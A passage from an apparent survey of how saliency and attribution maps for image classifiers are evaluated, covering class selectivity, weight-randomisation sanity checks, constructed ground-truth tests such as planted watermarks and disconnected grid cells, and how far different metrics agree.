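A and B mark the same two pixels, but the Euclidean distance between them is √8 ≈ 2.83. A and C are only √4 = 2 apart, even though they mark entirely different pixels. A viewer comparing the marked regions would say that A and B agree, yet they are the most different pair by distance. Similarly, the gradient's fine pattern may change with the neuron while the region it marks stays the same.

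The distance was also large in a VGG network with random weights, which had learned no evidence for any class. A large distance therefore doesn't show that a map has located what distinguishes two classes.

*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) identifies another way to get a misleading distance. Deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, can return a map of zeros for a class with a negative logit. If the map for one class is (3, 4) and the map for another is (0, 0), the distance is 5 even if the method returns (3, 4) for every class with a positive logit and so isn't selective among those classes. For pairs of logits with the same sign, the paper found distances of zero in some images.

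Maps of random noise would also differ greatly between classes, so *COSE* (2023) combines sensitivity with consistency. A method scores well only if its maps are similar for images with the same predicted class and different for images with different predicted classes. This penalises noise, but because it compares different images, it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the output neuron on one photograph.

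Correlations can mislead in the opposite direction if part of a map is the same for every class. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) found an example in VideoMamba, a classifier that processes a video as a sequence of patches. On 300 clips of 16 frames, Layer-CAM, a variant of CAM, gave its highest score to the first frame in 86.7 per cent of cases, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. A version of LRP for this type of network did so in 67.0 per cent. Trędowicz and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the network reads the patches. Such a peak could raise the correlation between the maps for two actions even if the rest of each map was different.

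The paper's own method, READ, chose the first frame in 28.0 per cent of the same clips. It divides each frame's score by the square root of an estimate of how much could reach the output from that frame, regardless of its content or the target class. This reduces the shared pattern but does not remove it.

### Contrastive maps and other remedies

Subtracting what a map shares with the maps for other classes can make it more selective. In an example from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, the ordinary map for "elephant" also marks the zebra in a photograph of both animals. The contrastive version creates an artificial "non-elephant" neuron by reversing the sign of every weight into the elephant neuron. It then subtracts the non-elephant map from the elephant map and keeps only the positive values. The resulting map marks the elephant much more clearly, which is consistent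 with the contrastive version's lead in Fong and Vedaldi's pointing test.

The same idea can separate the two neurons in the matrix example. After three layers, their maps are (14, 13) and (13, 14). Dividing each map by its sum and subtracting B's from A's gives (0.037, −0.037). If we keep the positive part and rescale it to a maximum of 1, the map for neuron A becomes (1, 0), which looks perfectly selective. But that map comes from a difference of less than 4 per cent of the total, and the difference shrinks to a third of its size with each further layer. The contrastive map shows where the maps for A and B differ, but not how much each pixel mattered to A.

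Sixt and colleagues accept that contrastive methods improve selectivity, but they show that the underlying convergence remains. They expect the maps to lose their selectivity again in a network with more fully connected layers. Someone can still use the difference to find the elephant, but to know what the network used to recognise it, they need evidence that the difference is more than a small remainder.

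Another remedy is to compute the map at a different layer. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure of class sensitivity and found that the networks' features are less class-sensitive closer to the input. This helps explain why Grad-CAM works poorly at earlier layers. Grad-CAM averages each feature map's gradient over all positions, which discards differences between positions. If the gradient of the "dog" score is 3 on the dog and −3 on the cat, and the gradient of the "cat" score is the reverse, both average to 0. Late layers are more selective, but their maps are coarser.

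Keeping the sign of the evidence also helps make a map selective. Rebuffi and colleagues propose NormGrad, which multiplies the size of the gradient at each position by the size of the activations there, so positions that count for or against the class can both get high values. Suppose an image shows a dog and a cat. The dog contributes 2 to the "dog" logit and −2 to the "cat" logit, and the cat does the reverse. A map that uses only sizes gives both animals a 2, whichever class the tester chooses. The paper's selective version first sets negative contributions to zero, so it marks only the animal that matches the chosen class.

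Rebuffi and colleagues also add a step of gradient descent, the procedure used in training, when they calculate the map. They present this as a way to increase the class sensitivity of any saliency method.

### Randomising the weights

Selecting a different class is closely related to randomising the network's last layer. The logit for class k is v_k·h, where h holds the activations from the layer below and v_k holds the last layer's weights for that class. The backward pass begins by sending v_k down through the network. Selecting class B instead of class A replaces v_A with v_B, while randomising the last layer replaces v_A with a random vector. Neither change affects the activations, masks or switches in the layers below, so a method whose map doesn't depend on the vector sent down fails both tests.

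Adebayo and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) turned weight randomisation into a general test. They randomised the layers either cumulatively or one at a time with the others left intact, and compared the new maps with the originals. Their reasoning is clearest for a linear model. Its gradient map consists of its weights, so changing the weights has to change the map. They also retrained networks on shuffled labels, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes, because a map that depends on what the network learned from its labels should change when the labels do.

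Sixt and colleagues later confirmed a bug in the original study's code that kept guided backpropagation's maps identical when the early layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation still failed when they randomised only the last layer. Several methods that the original study didn't test also failed, including excitation backpropagation and some versions of LRP.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises the broader objection that the result depends on the images and the task. Its networks were trained on pictures containing more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed. Their maps marked the object that determined the label and looked different from the maps of a random network. The paper concludes that sanity checks give no reason to prefer one of these methods over the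 other.

This is compatible with the evidence that guided backpropagation is unselective, because the two tests make different comparisons. A network trained to recognise digits and one trained to recognise shapes can have different convolutional layers, and according to Nie and colleagues, these layers determine which patches guided backpropagation redraws. The method's maps can therefore differ between two trained networks but not between two output neurons of one network. A method that passes a weight randomisation test still needs to be tested by changing the selected neuron.

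### When two maps should be alike

Selectivity tests usually assume that a classifier relies on different evidence for different classes, which may be mostly false for two breeds of terrier. The output neurons for both breeds might respond to the same fur and ears, with only a small difference around the muzzle, so faithful maps would be nearly identical. A tester can reduce this problem by using photographs that contain two unrelated objects, or images tiled from several classes.

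Using the lowest-scoring class doesn't solve the problem either. In a photograph of a dog, the "airliner" logit may be very low because features of the dog reduce it. Suppose the gradient is (2, 0) for "dog" and (−3, 0) for "airliner", with the dog at the first position. Maps of absolute values would mark only the dog for both classes. Both maps would correctly show what each logit depends on, but a user would be wrong to take the second as evidence *for* an airliner. Signed maps would show a positive value at the dog for "dog" and a negative one for "airliner".

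Mahendran and Vedaldi's gradient result needs to be interpreted with the same care. A gradient map is the exact derivative of the selected neuron, so if the map changes little when another neuron is selected, the two neurons have similar derivatives. The similarity may come from the network rather than an error in the map. Similar maps from guided backpropagation or the DeConvNet don't show that the derivatives are similar, because the altered rules of these methods can remove differences that the true derivatives contain.

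Whether the map explains a logit or a softmax probability also affects how selective it should be. The gradient of the probability of class A is

∇P_A = P_A (∇S_A − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k)

The formula subtracts a weighted average of all the logits' gradients. If every logit's gradient contains the same component, this component cancels, much as it does in a contrastive map. With only two classes, the formula becomes

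∇P_A = P_A P_B (∇S_A − ∇S_B) = −∇P_B

If the logit gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 3), the logit maps mark different pixels. The probability maps are multiples of (2, −3) and (−2, 3), so their absolute values are identical after rescaling. This happens in every two-class network, because anything that raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount. Counting the identical maps as a failure would penalise a method for computing the gradients correctly. Mahendran and Vedaldi, Nie and colleagues, and Sixt and colleagues avoided this problem by using outputs before the softmax.

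A selective map can still be wrong about what the classifier relies on. A program could draw a different random map for each class and score as highly selective on most of these measures. An object detector could outline the dog for "dog" and the cat for "cat" without using the classifier at all. Contrastive excitation backpropagation was designed to be selective, but it marked the truck's bumper, which failed Fong and Vedaldi's deletion check.

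Deletion can supply some of the missing evidence if the tester records both logits. Suppose that removing the dog lowers the "dog" logit by 4 and leaves the "cat" logit unchanged, while removing the cat lowers only the "cat" logit, by 3. The two neurons then appear to rely on different regions, and a method that returns the same map for both has failed. If removing the fur lowers the logits of both terrier breeds by similar amounts, we should expect similar maps. The comparison again needs a removal operator, but damage that lowers every logit equally is easier to recognise when the tester measures more than one logit.

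## Tests in which the region the model uses is known

A box test leaves the photograph intact and needs no further runs of the network, but a miss is hard to interpret because nobody knows whether the classifier relied on the object in the box. To remove this doubt, some researchers build the pictures, the training labels or the network so that they know in advance which region the output depends on, and then check whether the map marks it. How sure they can be of that region varies a lot. A tester who tiles ordinary photographs has to assume that the score for each class comes from the tile showing that class, while a tester who sets every weight by hand can calculate the effect of each pixel.

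### Tiled photographs

The grid pointing game joins n × n photographs of different classes into one picture. The tester computes a map for one of the classes and finds the share of its positive values that lie in that class's cell:

L = positive attribution in the cell / positive attribution in the whole picture

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) credit the test to Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, and mention two other groups that have used such mosaics. The tester knows where each cell begins and ends, so nobody has to draw a box. The cell also includes the photograph's background, so if a network recognises polar bears by the snow, a map that marks the snow still gets full credit.

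A map with the same value everywhere scores 1/n², which is 1/4 on a 2 by 2 grid and 1/9 on a 3 by 3 grid. A method that lacks selectivity, and so gives the same map whichever class is chosen, also averages 1/n². On a 3 by 3 grid, its scores for the nine classes add up to 1, so their average is 1/9. The centre baseline, a blob at the centre of the picture, beat several published methods on ImageNet boxes. Here it scores 1 for the middle photograph and 0 for the other eight, so it has no advantage.

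A cell's neighbours can also affect the score for its class, which weakens the test. Testers try to prevent this by using only photographs that the network classifies with a probability of at least 0.99, but this isn't enough. Suppose a network averages its class scores over all positions. A photograph of a terrier has an average score of 12 for "terrier" and 0 for every other class. A photograph of a spaniel has 12 for "spaniel" but also 4 for "terrier", because the two breeds share some features. With 1,000 classes, the network gives each photograph's correct label a probability of about 0.99. Suppose we now place both in a 2 by 2 grid with two photographs that score 0 for "terrier". If we ignore effects at the borders, the "terrier" logit is (12 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 4. A quarter of it comes from the spaniel, so a perfectly faithful map would score 0.75 on the test.

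Rao and colleagues found a case like this with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. Occlusion, which measures the actual change in the score, marked both dogs.

### Rendered scenes and pasted objects

Researchers can control the evidence more closely by generating the images themselves. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes on a plain grey surface and a network that answers questions about them. If the question is what colour the small cube is, they expect the map to mark the small cube. A different question about the same scene has a different target. Their dataset has 10,000 scenes with 3 to 10 objects each, 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 that can involve several, such as counting questions. One of their two scores uses the share of the map's total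 that lies on the target, and the other uses the ranks of the map's pixels, so neither requires the map to cover the whole object.

The grey surface contains no information about the answer, so a network can't use it as a shortcut the way it can use snow. But the design doesn't show which objects the network uses. The network may have to process the other shapes to find the small cube, so a faithful map could mark some of them too.

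Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, checked reliance by experiment. They cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Ten objects and ten scenes, with 1,000 pictures for each combination, gave 100,000 pictures. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then measured the accuracy of both with parts of the picture missing:

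| Test pictures | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy, so each network depends almost entirely on its own part of the picture. The test in the second row needs no artificial fill, because removing a pasted object restores the original photograph.

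Yang and Kim score comparisons because they don't claim to know exactly how important an object is. The object should get more attribution in the object network's map than in the scene network's. In the scene network's map, it should get less attribution than the scenery it covers. A random region would meet this second condition about half the time. Grad-CAM did well on both comparisons. The plain gradient did well on the second but poorly on the first. Guided backpropagation's maps still showed the edges of the pasted dog even when the dog hardly mattered to the network.

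In another test, Yang and Kim optimised a dog-like patch so that adding it to a scene left the logits almost unchanged. For most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient, over 80 per cent of pictures had much more attribution on the patch than on the scenery it replaced. Yang and Kim count these maps as false alarms, but the maps may be correct, because the patch could contain evidence for and against the class that cancels out. Since they kept only the positive part of each map, a method that correctly reported both kinds of evidence would still appear to have raised the patch's attribution.

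They also tried to vary the dog's importance gradually. They trained ten scene networks, with the dog in every picture of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to ten. Bamboo forest was always one of these classes. A dog that appears in fewer classes is a better clue, so removing it should lower the accuracy more. In the first six networks, removing the dog lowered the accuracy on bamboo forests by between 14 and 21 points. In the last four, the accuracy changed by at most 2 points. The networks therefore form two groups more than a gradual scale, so a map that separates the two groups can correlate well with the accuracy drop.

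Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a network can always name a scene from the background alone, however well the pasted object predicts the label. The accuracy drops show that the first six networks did use the dog, which partly answers the objection. But these networks still recognised at least three-quarters of the bamboo forests without the dog, so it was only part of their evidence. Zhou and colleagues also examined a dataset by Adebayo and colleagues in which dogs and birds each have their own type of background. A network trained on this dataset was supposed to rely on the background. Zhou and colleagues trained one and found high accuracy from the background alone, from the animal alone and from both together, so its reliance on the background could not safely be assumed.

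### Rules that combine several objects

The tests above mostly concern a network that needs one object or one background. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) tested whether maps can reveal more complicated rules. Their pictures are 64 by 64 pixels, with white objects at random positions on black. A picture can contain an A, a B or no letter. A large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4 pixels can each be present or absent, which gives 12 types of picture.

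They trained networks on seven rules, two of them simple. Examples are:

- Simple: the label is 1 if the large box is present.
- Joint: the label is 1 if both boxes are present.
- Conditional: if the large box is present, the label is 1 only if the small box is present too. If the large box is absent, the label is 1 for B and 0 for A.

A trained network may not have learned the intended rule, so Kim and colleagues tested each network on new pictures of every type and found nearly perfect accuracy. They could also generate any number of pictures that differ in a single object, so they could confirm which objects changed the output. Under the joint rule, for example, adding a letter should never change the output.

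Each map gets two scores, the share of its total that falls on the objects that matter and the share that falls on the objects that don't. A map succeeds if the first share is above 0.5, and fails outright if the second share is larger than the first. The large box covers 2.4 per cent of the picture and the small box 0.4 per cent, so a map can fall well short of 0.5 and still be far better than random.

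On the simple rules, most methods passed on average, as expected from their published pointing scores, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, the DeConvNet and guided backpropagation did not. Even the better methods did worse when the picture contained more irrelevant objects. Only a version of DeepLIFT succeeded for both simple rules on every type of picture containing relevant and irrelevant objects.

The methods did much worse on the complex rules. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT barely reached 0.5 on average, and Grad-CAM fell further. Only one method, a version of LRP on the joint rule, succeeded on every type of picture for a complex rule. Under the conditional rule described above, most methods correctly favoured the letter when the small box was present and the large box was absent. When the large box was present, the letter no longer mattered, and all of them failed. The maps may have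 been marking the letter whether or not the network was using it.

This is a serious problem for anyone trying to find out which rule a network follows. Maps from integrated gradients, one of the better methods, marked nearly every object under every rule. A method can have this problem and still score well on ordinary pointing, where one object is supposed to matter.

The results were similar for deeper networks, including VGG. Kim and colleagues also replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, while the rules still depended only on the letter and boxes. With these backgrounds, every method scored far below 0.5 on its worst type of picture, even for the simple rules.

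The answer key is incomplete, however. Under the joint rule, a picture with only the large box gets the label 0 because the small box is missing. Kim and colleagues list no object that the map should mark in this case, yet the network's output depends on every place where the small box could have been, since drawing one there would change the label.

### Labels that only a planted mark can predict

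Zhou and colleagues deal with both missing evidence and unwanted shortcuts. They imagine a network that detects cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre, where the cancer centre stamps a small watermark on its images. The network might learn either the watermark or the medical signs. To force it to use the watermark, they make the medical signs unreliable:

1. Keep each training and test label with probability r and flip it otherwise.
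2. Add the watermark to every image whose new label is positive.
3. Train a network on the altered images and measure its accuracy.

A network that ignores the watermark can't have an expected accuracy above max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5 the labels are random, so such a network should be right half the time. On a test set of 200 images, the probability that it gets 95 per cent or more right is about 10⁻⁴⁴. An accuracy of 95 per cent therefore shows that the network uses the watermark, however it was trained.

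The region counted as correct must include every place where a mark could appear. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have it at the bottom. A network could label an image negative because the top is empty, so a map that highlights the empty top edge can be correct. Zhou and colleagues accept attribution anywhere in the combined region.

Researchers trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, each with one of five alterations: a watermark, blur, added noise, or a change of brightness or hue. They assigned the labels at random, so a network could predict them accurately only by using the alteration. Seventy networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, and for these nearly all of the map's total should have been inside the altered region. The best method was SHAP, which estimates a feature's average effect over many combinations of other features. It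 put 69 per cent of its total inside the altered regions, which covered 40 per cent of the image on average. A random map would have put about 40 per cent there, so SHAP's result was roughly halfway between chance and a perfect score.

The maps were better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence. Methods such as LIME hide parts of an image, which can remove a watermark but can't create one. Zhou and colleagues also found that most maps didn't mark the altered region more strongly as a network's accuracy rose during training, although the network must have been relying on it more. SHAP consistently marked the watermark more strongly as accuracy rose. It also did better on more visible watermarks, but developers most need help with those that are hard to see.

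Even a faithful map may not get a perfect score for some alterations. A network might detect that a patch is too bright by comparing it with the rest of the photograph. A faithful map could then mark pixels outside the patch, even though those pixels carry no information about the label by themselves. The watermark is a fairer test, because a network can recognise it without its surroundings.

Researchers have used the same approach with text. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol in which Bastings and colleagues plant particular words as shortcuts, verify that the trained model uses them, and check whether the attribution method ranks them near the top. Verifying that the model uses the words is essential, because a map that omits a planted word is correct if the model never learned to use it. A similar test would suit backdoor triggers, which are marks an attacker plants in training data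 to force a chosen label.

### Disconnected cells

Changing the network can guarantee which region the model uses, regardless of training. Rao and colleagues did this because the grid pointing game lacks such a guarantee. In their DiFull test, each photograph in the grid passes through the convolutional layers separately, and each cell has its own copy of the classification layers. The output for the top-left cell then has no connection to the other three photographs, so any attribution outside that cell must be wrong. They also put a second photograph of the same class in the bottom-right corner to detect methods that mark everything resembling the class.

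Grad-CAM fails here because it uses one weight for each feature map. Suppose a feature map responds to dogs' ears, with a value of 5 in the top-left and bottom-right cells and 0 in the other two. The gradient of the top-left output is 0.4 in its own cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to get 0.4/4 = 0.1 and multiplies the whole feature map by that average. Both dogs therefore get 0.5, and the score is only 0.5. Layer-CAM, a variant that doesn't average the gradient, avoids the error by multiplying the gradient and the feature map position by position, which gives 2 for the connected dog and 0 for the other.

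Rao and colleagues ran the ordinary grid game and DiFull on 2 by 2 grids, computing 2,000 maps for each method and setting. They also computed maps at several depths. Grad-CAM normally explains only the layers after the last convolution, while gradient methods explain the whole network, which is harder. A fair comparison can treat the earlier layers as preprocessing and have every method explain the same remaining layers.

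| Method | Ordinary grid, whole network | Ordinary grid, from last convolutional layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input and integrated gradients | Near chance | About as good as Grad-CAM | Nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Very poor | Good | Also marks the disconnected copy |
| Occlusion | Weaker | Better | Good |
| RISE | Poor | Poor | Poor |

RISE is the attribution method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with their deletion score. It covers the picture with random masks, so pixels outside the cell get credit whenever they share a mask with pixels inside it.

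Comparing the methods at the same layer removes most of Grad-CAM's apparent lead over the gradient methods. Smoothing the maps had a similar effect. When Rao and colleagues smoothed integrated gradients with a kernel 257 pixels wide, on pictures 448 pixels wide, the maps for a whole VGG network scored higher than Grad-CAM's maps from the last layer. Smoothing a signed map makes positive and negative values cancel, which leaves the net contribution of each neighbourhood. Smoothing gradient × input didn't help in networks with batch normalisation, a common step that recentres the values between layers.

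A map that fails DiFull is wrong, but passing is only weak evidence that a map is right. Gradient methods pass because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero, and the score doesn't depend on how they distribute attribution within the connected cell. Guided backpropagation also scores nearly perfectly, although it tends to redraw whatever picture is in the connected cell. In the longer study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), Rao and colleagues call DiFull a coarse sanity check, which any faithful method should pass but an unfaithful one may pass too.

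A network with disconnected cells is unusual, but the one in the DiPart test is closer to normal. It keeps a separate output for each cell but lets the convolutional layers run across the borders, so nearby pixels in other cells can have some influence. The results were much the same. Grad-CAM's error comes from its formula, which is the same in any network, so disconnecting the cells only makes the error visible.

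The longer study extended the tests to seven convolutional networks and to LRP. LRP scored well on the ordinary grid at every depth with rules that strongly favour positive contributions, but did poorly, especially at the input, with rules that treat positive and negative contributions more equally. LRP can also give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Rao and colleagues used this to build a network in which LRP gives high attribution to pixels that do not affect the output.

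### A network with hand-set weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, argue that designing the data is not enough to establish which region a network uses. They trained a network on pictures in which objects at the centre and near the edge were both meant to matter. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training pictures while using only the objects near the edge. A tester who trusted the design would have given a faithful map a lower score for leaving out the centre.

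They therefore set the weights of a network by hand. Its task is to name the colour that covers the most pixels, among several coloured patches on a background. The basic component detects whether a whole number x equals N, using only ReLUs:

I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

I_N(x) = ReLU(I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x))

The indicator I_{>i} is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. To detect the value 5, the network subtracts I_{>5} from I_{>4}. For x = 5 this gives 1 − 0 = 1, and for x = 6 it gives 1 − 1 = 0. Three such detectors, for red, green and blue, identify an exact colour. Later layers count the matching pixels, and the count is the colour's logit. One of the finished networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters.

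Every coloured pixel matters, and all pixels of one colour matter equally. The softmax also makes pixels of the other colours count against the target, so Zhang and colleagues know the sign of each contribution. They compare the map with these known contributions using precision and recall. Precision is the share of the map's total that falls on relevant pixels, and recall is the average map value on those pixels after rescaling. The F₁ score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a method fails if its score is below 0.5. For example, a method with a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.50 passes with a score of 0.57.

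The results depended heavily on each method's settings:

- Integrated gradients and occlusion passed when the replacement colour was the true background (20, 20, 20), but failed with black (0, 0, 0).
- LIME passed or failed depending on the program that divided the picture into regions.
- DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got the sign wrong.
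- Grad-CAM and the extremal perturbations of Fong and colleagues passed for pixels that support the class. The extremal masks had low precision because they also included other pixels.

The baseline colour matters for integrated gradients because the method multiplies its averaged gradient by the difference between each pixel and the baseline. If the baseline is the true background colour, this difference is zero for every background pixel, so none of them can get any attribution. If the baseline is black, the difference is 20 in each colour channel, so background pixels can wrongly get attribution. The true background colour works well as a baseline here, but an ordinary photograph has no single correct background colour to use.

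Zhang and colleagues also used the known answer to check deletion and insertion scores. They gave the network extra channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and feed randomly weighted signals into the later layers, to imitate a trained network's response to strange inputs. The rank correlation between insertion scores and the known answer was 0.02 with these channels and 0.42 without them. For deletion scores, it was 0.47 with them and 0.61 without. Unfamiliar replacement colours can therefore distort both scores, as critics of deletion had suspected, but they don't account for all of the disagreement with the known answer.

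### Whether the results carry over

Constructed tests let us know which region the model uses, but only for pictures and networks that differ from the ones people want to explain. The usual defence of these tests is that they are easier than real problems. Yang and Kim admit that a method that does well on their pictures may still fail on natural ones, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one. Kim and colleagues provide some evidence for this argument, since every method they tested got worse when they added real backgrounds.

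The argument works only if the constructed problem is easier in the ways that matter to the method. A network that responds to one exact shade of orange but not to similar shades has abrupt steps that a trained network may not have. Integrated gradients averages slopes between two images, so these steps could cause errors that would be rare in other networks. Zhang and colleagues accept that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. They claim only that a failure disproves the claim that a method is faithful for every network of a given class. They found similar behaviour in a VGG network trained on ImageNet, where changing the baseline of integrated gradients changed which objects the map marked, but there they had no known answer to show which map was right.

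Recent work has mostly broadened the range of constructed problems. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) pair generated datasets with models whose mechanisms they know, and test one behaviour at a time, such as features that interact, contributions that cancel or outputs that jump. This makes a failure easier to diagnose than a low average over many pictures. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (September 2026) defines the correct answer by intervening on the model. The features can be regions of an image, stretches of a time series or columns of a table. This definition specifies which changes a map should predict. But a larger collection of constructed models doesn't by itself show how a method will behave on a classifier trained on photographs. The studies by Rao and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues also leave out vision transformers.

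Zhou and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy, a "dry run" before the real analysis. A hospital that worries about watermarks could take its own X-rays, randomise the labels, add a watermark and train the same type of network it plans to use. If the attribution method misses the watermark, the hospital has good reason not to rely on the method for the real network. If the method finds the watermark, the result applies mainly to similar marks, because the scores in the bird experiments depended strongly on the type of alteration. A method that finds a watermark could still miss a slight change in brightness.

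## Whether the tests agree with one another

Most people who use attribution maps will choose a method from published scores rather than build a test network with a planted watermark. This works only if the different tests favour the same methods. The 2017 results cast doubt on that, because contrastive excitation backpropagation came first in the pointing test and almost last in the localisation test.

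Researchers usually measure agreement between tests with a rank correlation, which is negative if one test's ranking of the attribution methods tends to reverse the other's. They also check whether a test ranks the methods consistently from one image to the next.

### Consistency from photograph to photograph

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, took their approach from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. A reliable test gives consistent results, and a valid test measures what its designers intend. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) notes that reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. A score that always ranked the same bad method first would be reliable but not valid.

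Tomsett and colleagues treat each photograph as a judge that ranks the attribution methods, and measure the judges' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

Here D_o is the disagreement observed between photographs and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For two methods and a large number of photographs, α is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of photographs on which the first method does better. If that share is 55 per cent of 10,000 photographs, the first method's lead is almost certainly real, but α is only 0.01. At 90 per cent, α is 0.64. A published average can therefore be correct but give almost no guidance on which method to trust for a particular photograph.

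Tomsett and colleagues tested four attribution methods and an edge detector on one small network, trained on CIFAR-10 to 86 per cent accuracy. They scored the maps by deleting pixels in both orders, highest attribution first and lowest first, and by the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the effect of replacing that pixel alone. They found that the scores varied a lot between photographs and depended on details such as the replacement colour. The scores could be unreliable for individual maps and did not seem to measure the same property.

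### Insertion against deletion

In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023) ran eight attribution methods on ImageNet photographs. For each method, they checked whether the maps that did well on one test also did well on another. The ranges below cover the eight methods on ResNet-50.

| Pair of tests | Correlation across photographs |
|---|---|
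| Deletion and ROAD | 0.70 to 0.93 |
| Insertion and deletion | −0.72 to −0.64 |
| Insertion and ROAD | −0.90 to −0.67 |
| Insertion and pointing | −0.22 to −0.13 |
| Deletion and pointing | −0.05 to 0.09 |
| ROAD and pointing | −0.13 to 0.06 |

Vandersmissen and Oramas state that they made all the test scores run in the same direction, so a negative correlation means that maps that do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. They conclude that the insertion and deletion tests define a good map in opposite ways.

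The photographs may explain much of this. In the earlier dog example, the good ranking had an insertion score of 0.70 and a deletion score of 0.225. Suppose the network's probabilities for a second photograph are a third as high at every step. Its scores are then 0.23 and 0.075, so it looks worse on insertion and better on deletion, although both maps rank the patches equally well. Low probabilities must have been common, because the study scored the correct label even on the quarter of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Dividing each curve by the photograph's original probability would remove this effect.

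The weak correlations with pointing fit the view that where an object is and what the classifier relies on are separate matters. But they are limited evidence for it, because between 80 and 93 per cent of the maps were hits, which left little variation for other scores to correlate with.

A second experiment gives better evidence of a conflict, because it changes the maps but not the photographs. Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the grainy maps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Insertion scores improved and deletion scores got slightly worse. The largest change was in average drop, the share of the class's probability that disappears when the photograph is multiplied by the map. For integrated gradients, it fell from 96.9 to 45.0 per cent (lower is better). Since the blur adds no information, most of that gain must come from the map's texture. Multiplying a photograph by a map with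 a few extreme values turns nearly the whole photograph black. The pointing scores moved by less than half a point.

After blurring, SmoothGrad's ROAD score on ResNet-50 improved from 0.447 to 0.185, while its deletion score got worse. ROAD and deletion agree closely from photograph to photograph, so two tests can evidently give similar rankings of photographs by map quality and still rank the methods differently.

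### Dummy maps

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, computed 14 scores for nine attribution methods and three dummy maps that don't depend on the network: random numbers, an edge detector's output and a smooth blob at the centre. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with a third.

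The study compared scores using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of methods that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Six of the 14 scores concern faithfulness, and no two of these agreed significantly on all three combinations of network and dataset.

Some faithfulness scores ranked attribution methods differently depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. Stassin and colleagues tried black, white and two kinds of random fill. The order of methods was stable when they deleted whole patches, with τ above 0.85 between any two fills, but τ sometimes fell below 0.2 when they deleted single pixels.

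Vandersmissen and Oramas had ranked photographs within one method and concluded that such settings have only a limited effect on the rankings, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. The ranking of methods can change even when the ranking of photographs does not. If switching from black to white lowers every score of one method by 0.2, its photographs stay in the same order, but the method may drop from first place to last. Stassin and colleagues' result is therefore the relevant one for choosing a method.

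The dummy maps show that some scores are wrong, whatever they are supposed to measure. Single-pixel and patch deletion both ranked the random map well on ResNet-50, much as Gupta and colleagues had found with deletion. Another faithfulness score rated the central blob best or worst depending on the dataset. None of the six scores consistently ranked all three dummy maps near the bottom.

A good rank for the blob, unlike one for a random map, doesn't always mean the test is flawed. Many ImageNet objects are near the centre of the image, so the blob may well cover enough evidence for a confident classification. If it does, it should score highly on a test of sufficiency, and the result counts against the methods it beats.

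Stassin and colleagues also included a selectivity score, the distance between the maps for the predicted class and a random class. The edge detector and the blob did badly, as they should, because they give the same map for every class. The random map ranked artificially well because it is different every time. A selectivity test therefore needs a random map as a control, and a box test needs the blob.

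### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Most of these comparisons used convolutional networks. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues tested 13 methods on ResNet-50 and seven transformers or transformer hybrids, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs throughout.

The objects' bounding boxes cover 59 per cent of the picture on average, and a random point scores about 0.61 in the pointing game. Six of the 90 combinations of method and network scored lower, including Grad-CAM on EfficientViT-B2, at 0.55, and its variant Grad-CAM++ on a standard vision transformer, at 0.49.

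They also measured the share of each map's total attribution that lies inside the object's outline. The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad on five of the networks.

| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing | Grad-CAM, share in outline | VarGrad, pointing | VarGrad, share in outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
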